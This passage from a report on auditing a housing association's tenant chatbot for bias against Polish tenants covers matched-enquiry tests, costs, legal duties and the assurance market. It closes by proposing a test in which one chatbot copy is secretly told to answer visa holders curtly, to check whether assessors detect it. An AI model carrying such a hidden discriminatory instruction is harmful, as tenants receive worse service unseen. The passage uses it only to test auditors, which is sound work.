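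The computing needed to test the chatbot's outputs costs even less. Detecting a five-point gap takes about 3,200 replies in all. If each exchange used 1,700 tokens, including the standing instructions and retrieved documents, the test would process 5.4 million tokens. That would cost about $10 at the $1.90 per million tokens that Goodfire once charged for a larger model.

People's time costs far more than computing in both cases. The table assumes that a specialist charges $800 a day and that a staff member costs $25 an hour and takes 20 seconds to record whether a reply offers an appointment.

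| | Inspecting features | Matched enquiries |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | $60 | $10 |
| People | $4,000 for five days | $445 for about 18 hours |
| What the association gets | Features that may be worth testing further | An estimate of the gap between Polish and British tenants |

The difference between the figures matters more than their exact values, and it would remain even if any of the assumptions were far off. Staff could reduce the reading further by having a language model sort the replies and checking 200 by hand, which would take just over an hour. The supplier may limit or charge for test messages, so the contract should allow for a few thousand.

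Using real tenants' messages in a rented or hosted tool adds a legal step. Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-FACETS* that European data protection law requires a formal agreement before another company processes personal data on an organisation's behalf. Using invented messages instead avoids this requirement.

### Designing a test

Once the software runs, somebody has to decide what to compare. One interviewee in the study by Ojewale and colleagues said that many companies and institutions don't know where to start with auditing their use of machine learning. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of earlier research, similarly reports that many compliance staff and product managers felt unprepared to turn broad goals into something developers could implement.

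The same review cites a 2023 study in which many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to defend the model. Running many measures almost guarantees that at least one will make the model look fair. Suppose a chatbot is unfair and each of ten independent measures has a 30% chance of missing it. The chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. An association can avoid this problem by writing down one claim and one measure before it sees any results.

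A test can also fail because the messages aren't realistic. A government auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that altering inputs can still produce combinations that no real user has. Swapping "Poland" for "Leeds" in "I moved here from Poland and my settled status came through" describes a tenant who doesn't exist, so an odd reply would reveal little about the effect of nationality. Housing staff would immediately spot this problem, which an interpretability researcher might miss.

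Browser tools remove some of the programming. LLM-FACETS lets technical experts, domain experts and compliance officers test a chatbot's replies without writing code. One of its measures, faithfulness, splits a reply into claims and checks each against the documents the chatbot retrieved. If the repairs policy supported three of a reply's four claims, the reply would score 0.75. This would catch a chatbot that invents repair deadlines, but not one that gives British tenants a full answer and Polish tenants a curt one, since both replies could score 1. Staff would have to compare the replies in pairs themselves.

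Lucas and colleagues checked 18 of the tool's calculations against standard software, which is evidence that it computes the right numbers. This doesn't show whether a compliance officer would choose the right measure, and the PatchLens trials suggest that beginners need help with that kind of choice.

AI agents could also write the enquiries, rent the GPU and run the experiment. In the auditing games, agents often misused their tools, but having a model write many varied messages helped. An association could therefore have an agent draft 200 pairs and ask housing staff to remove the unrealistic ones.

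### Reading the result

Even people who work with numbers every day can struggle with explanations of a model. A data scientist told Evite and colleagues about using SHAP charts to present a credit-scoring model to a bank's business team. If the average applicant scored 50 and one applicant scored 35, SHAP might attribute +20 to that applicant's income and −35 to missed payments.

The business team didn't understand the SHAP charts because they were used to regression, in which income has one coefficient that applies to everybody. With SHAP, the same income can add 20 points to one applicant's score and 5 to another's, so a chart can show a cloud of dots where the team expected a single number. The data scientist built what Evite and colleagues call a "translation layer" by sorting each input's effect by hand into linear, inverse or complex.

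Translating a feature report would probably be harder than explaining a result based on income and missed payments. Those terms already mean something to a bank, whereas a feature's label is itself a guess. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 18 of the 43 respondents had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users. Most of them were academics, so an association's staff are unlikely to find it easier.

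A useful translation for the board would report what changed and how often, for example "Removing the model's information about visas changed its answer on urgency in 6 of 200 messages". The board can see from this how large the effect is, and can then ask whether removing something unrelated changes as many answers. It could do nothing with a statement such as "Feature 48,112 was active at the final token with a strength of 310".

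One finance professional used language models to make SHAP values more readable. Another warned that such an explanation may have little to do with the input and needs constant checking by hand. Staff can run a simple check themselves by giving the language model a copy of the results with the figures for Polish and British tenants swapped. If the summary still describes the same group as worse off, it is not based on the figures.

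### Deciding what to do about it

An organisation may be unable to act on a result even when it is clear. Of the 43 people surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 16 had trouble fitting explanation methods into their existing work. The researchers attribute this partly to the methods, which rarely specify what a user can change and who has the authority to change it. The association can edit the documents that its chatbot retrieves and perhaps its standing instructions, but only the supplier can retrain the model or alter its activations while it runs.

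Ojewale and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 152 audit practitioners, in which over 65% said the audited organisation had not committed to dealing with problems within a set time. One person they interviewed for their own study thought that designing the consequences of an audit should matter as much as designing the audit.

The board could therefore agree its responses before anyone runs a test:

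| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Matched enquiries show a gap of more than five points | Staff take over the affected requests, and the supplier has 30 days to fix and retest the chatbot |
| Steering with a feature changes replies, but matched enquiries show no gap | Staff write more enquiries on that topic, and the chatbot stays in use |
| A search finds no relevant feature | Nothing changes, and nobody reports this as a clean result |
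| The supplier's figures differ from the association's | Both sides check the version and instructions, then repeat the test |

Only a gap in the replies leads directly to action here, because a feature alone would be weak grounds for withdrawing a chatbot.

### What European law requires

In finance, regulators create much of the demand for explanations. A consultant who certifies AI systems told Evite and colleagues that a system without explainability would not get approval. Another participant, who worked under weaker regulation, rarely got questions about how models worked. Compliance was a goal for only four of the 43 people in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues.

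The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, who use it in their work. Its most detailed duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score people's credit or help public authorities decide who qualifies for benefits. This category would probably include a system that helped a public authority decide who gets housing assistance, but not a chatbot that answers questions about boilers.

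The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses like those above and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reports the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). From then on, deployers of high-risk systems will have these main duties:

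| Duty | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Follow the provider's instructions for use | Reading the documentation and staying within the intended uses |
| Assign human oversight | Choosing people with the competence, training and authority to intervene |
| Monitor the system | Watching how it performs, suspending it if it poses a risk, and reporting serious incidents |
| Keep automatic logs | Storing the logs under the deployer's control for at least six months |
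| Assess the effect on fundamental rights | Identifying who could suffer harm before first use; this applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers |
| Explain certain decisions | Telling a seriously affected person what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were |

None of these duties requires a deployer to inspect weights or activations. Article 14 comes closest, requiring that the people overseeing a high-risk system can interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. Lucas and colleagues read this as a practical need for evaluation tools that non-engineers can use. That seems right, but a tool that examines only the model's replies could meet the need.

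The Act puts more of the burden on providers. They must design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output. Owotogbe and colleagues note that breaching their duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers must also have written agreements on information and technical access with their component suppliers. The Act does not require a similar agreement between provider and deployer, so a deployer that wants technical access has to negotiate it.

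A housing association that operates only in Britain would normally be outside the Act, though its supplier may sell in the EU and prepare the same documents for all its customers. The British law that matters most to the board is the Equality Act 2010, which prohibits landlords and service providers from discriminating on grounds that include nationality. A tenant's complaint under that law would be about how they were treated. A report on the model's features might help explain the treatment but would not excuse it.

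### Sharing an assessor

Several organisations could share the cost of one assessor. If ten associations used the same supplier's chatbot and an audit cost $30,000, each would pay $3,000. The assessor would examine the shared model once, then test each association's own instructions and documents separately. Sharing would save much less if the supplier had fine-tuned a different version for every customer.

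The UK government counted more than 524 companies in the AI assurance market, which covers testing, auditing and certifying AI systems, and valued the market at about £1 billion in 2024. But it described the quality of their services as unclear and found that firms struggle to hire people who understand both machine learning and law and governance. It also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

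DG Cities' *AI assurance taxonomies* reports a survey of British business leaders whose organisations already used AI. Only 44% were comfortable demonstrating compliance with UK regulations, and half cited a limited understanding of assurance techniques. An earlier UK government market study, published in November 2024, concluded that buyers' lack of understanding was reducing demand and that limited information about new models was restricting supply.

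The government's remedy is to build an AI assurance profession. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* describes a group, set up for an initial year, that will write a code of ethics and a skills framework and map the information assessors need. In mid-2026 the industry still had no agreed skills framework or professional body to uphold standards, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step*. The government has set up an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, but the roadmap directs it mainly at the risks of highly capable systems.

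UKAS, the UK's accreditation body, is developing accreditation for firms that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A certificate would be useful evidence that a supplier has orderly procedures for handling AI, but it would not show whether the chatbot offers Polish and British tenants appointments equally often.

Until better credentials exist, the associations could test an assessor with a small auditing game before hiring one. The supplier would prepare two copies of the chatbot and instruct one of them to give shorter answers to anyone who mentions a visa. The assessor would have a day to test both copies, without seeing their instructions, and report whether either treats any group of tenants differently. Setting this up would take the supplier a few minutes, and an assessor who misses such a crude fault is unlikely to find those that are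 harder to detect.
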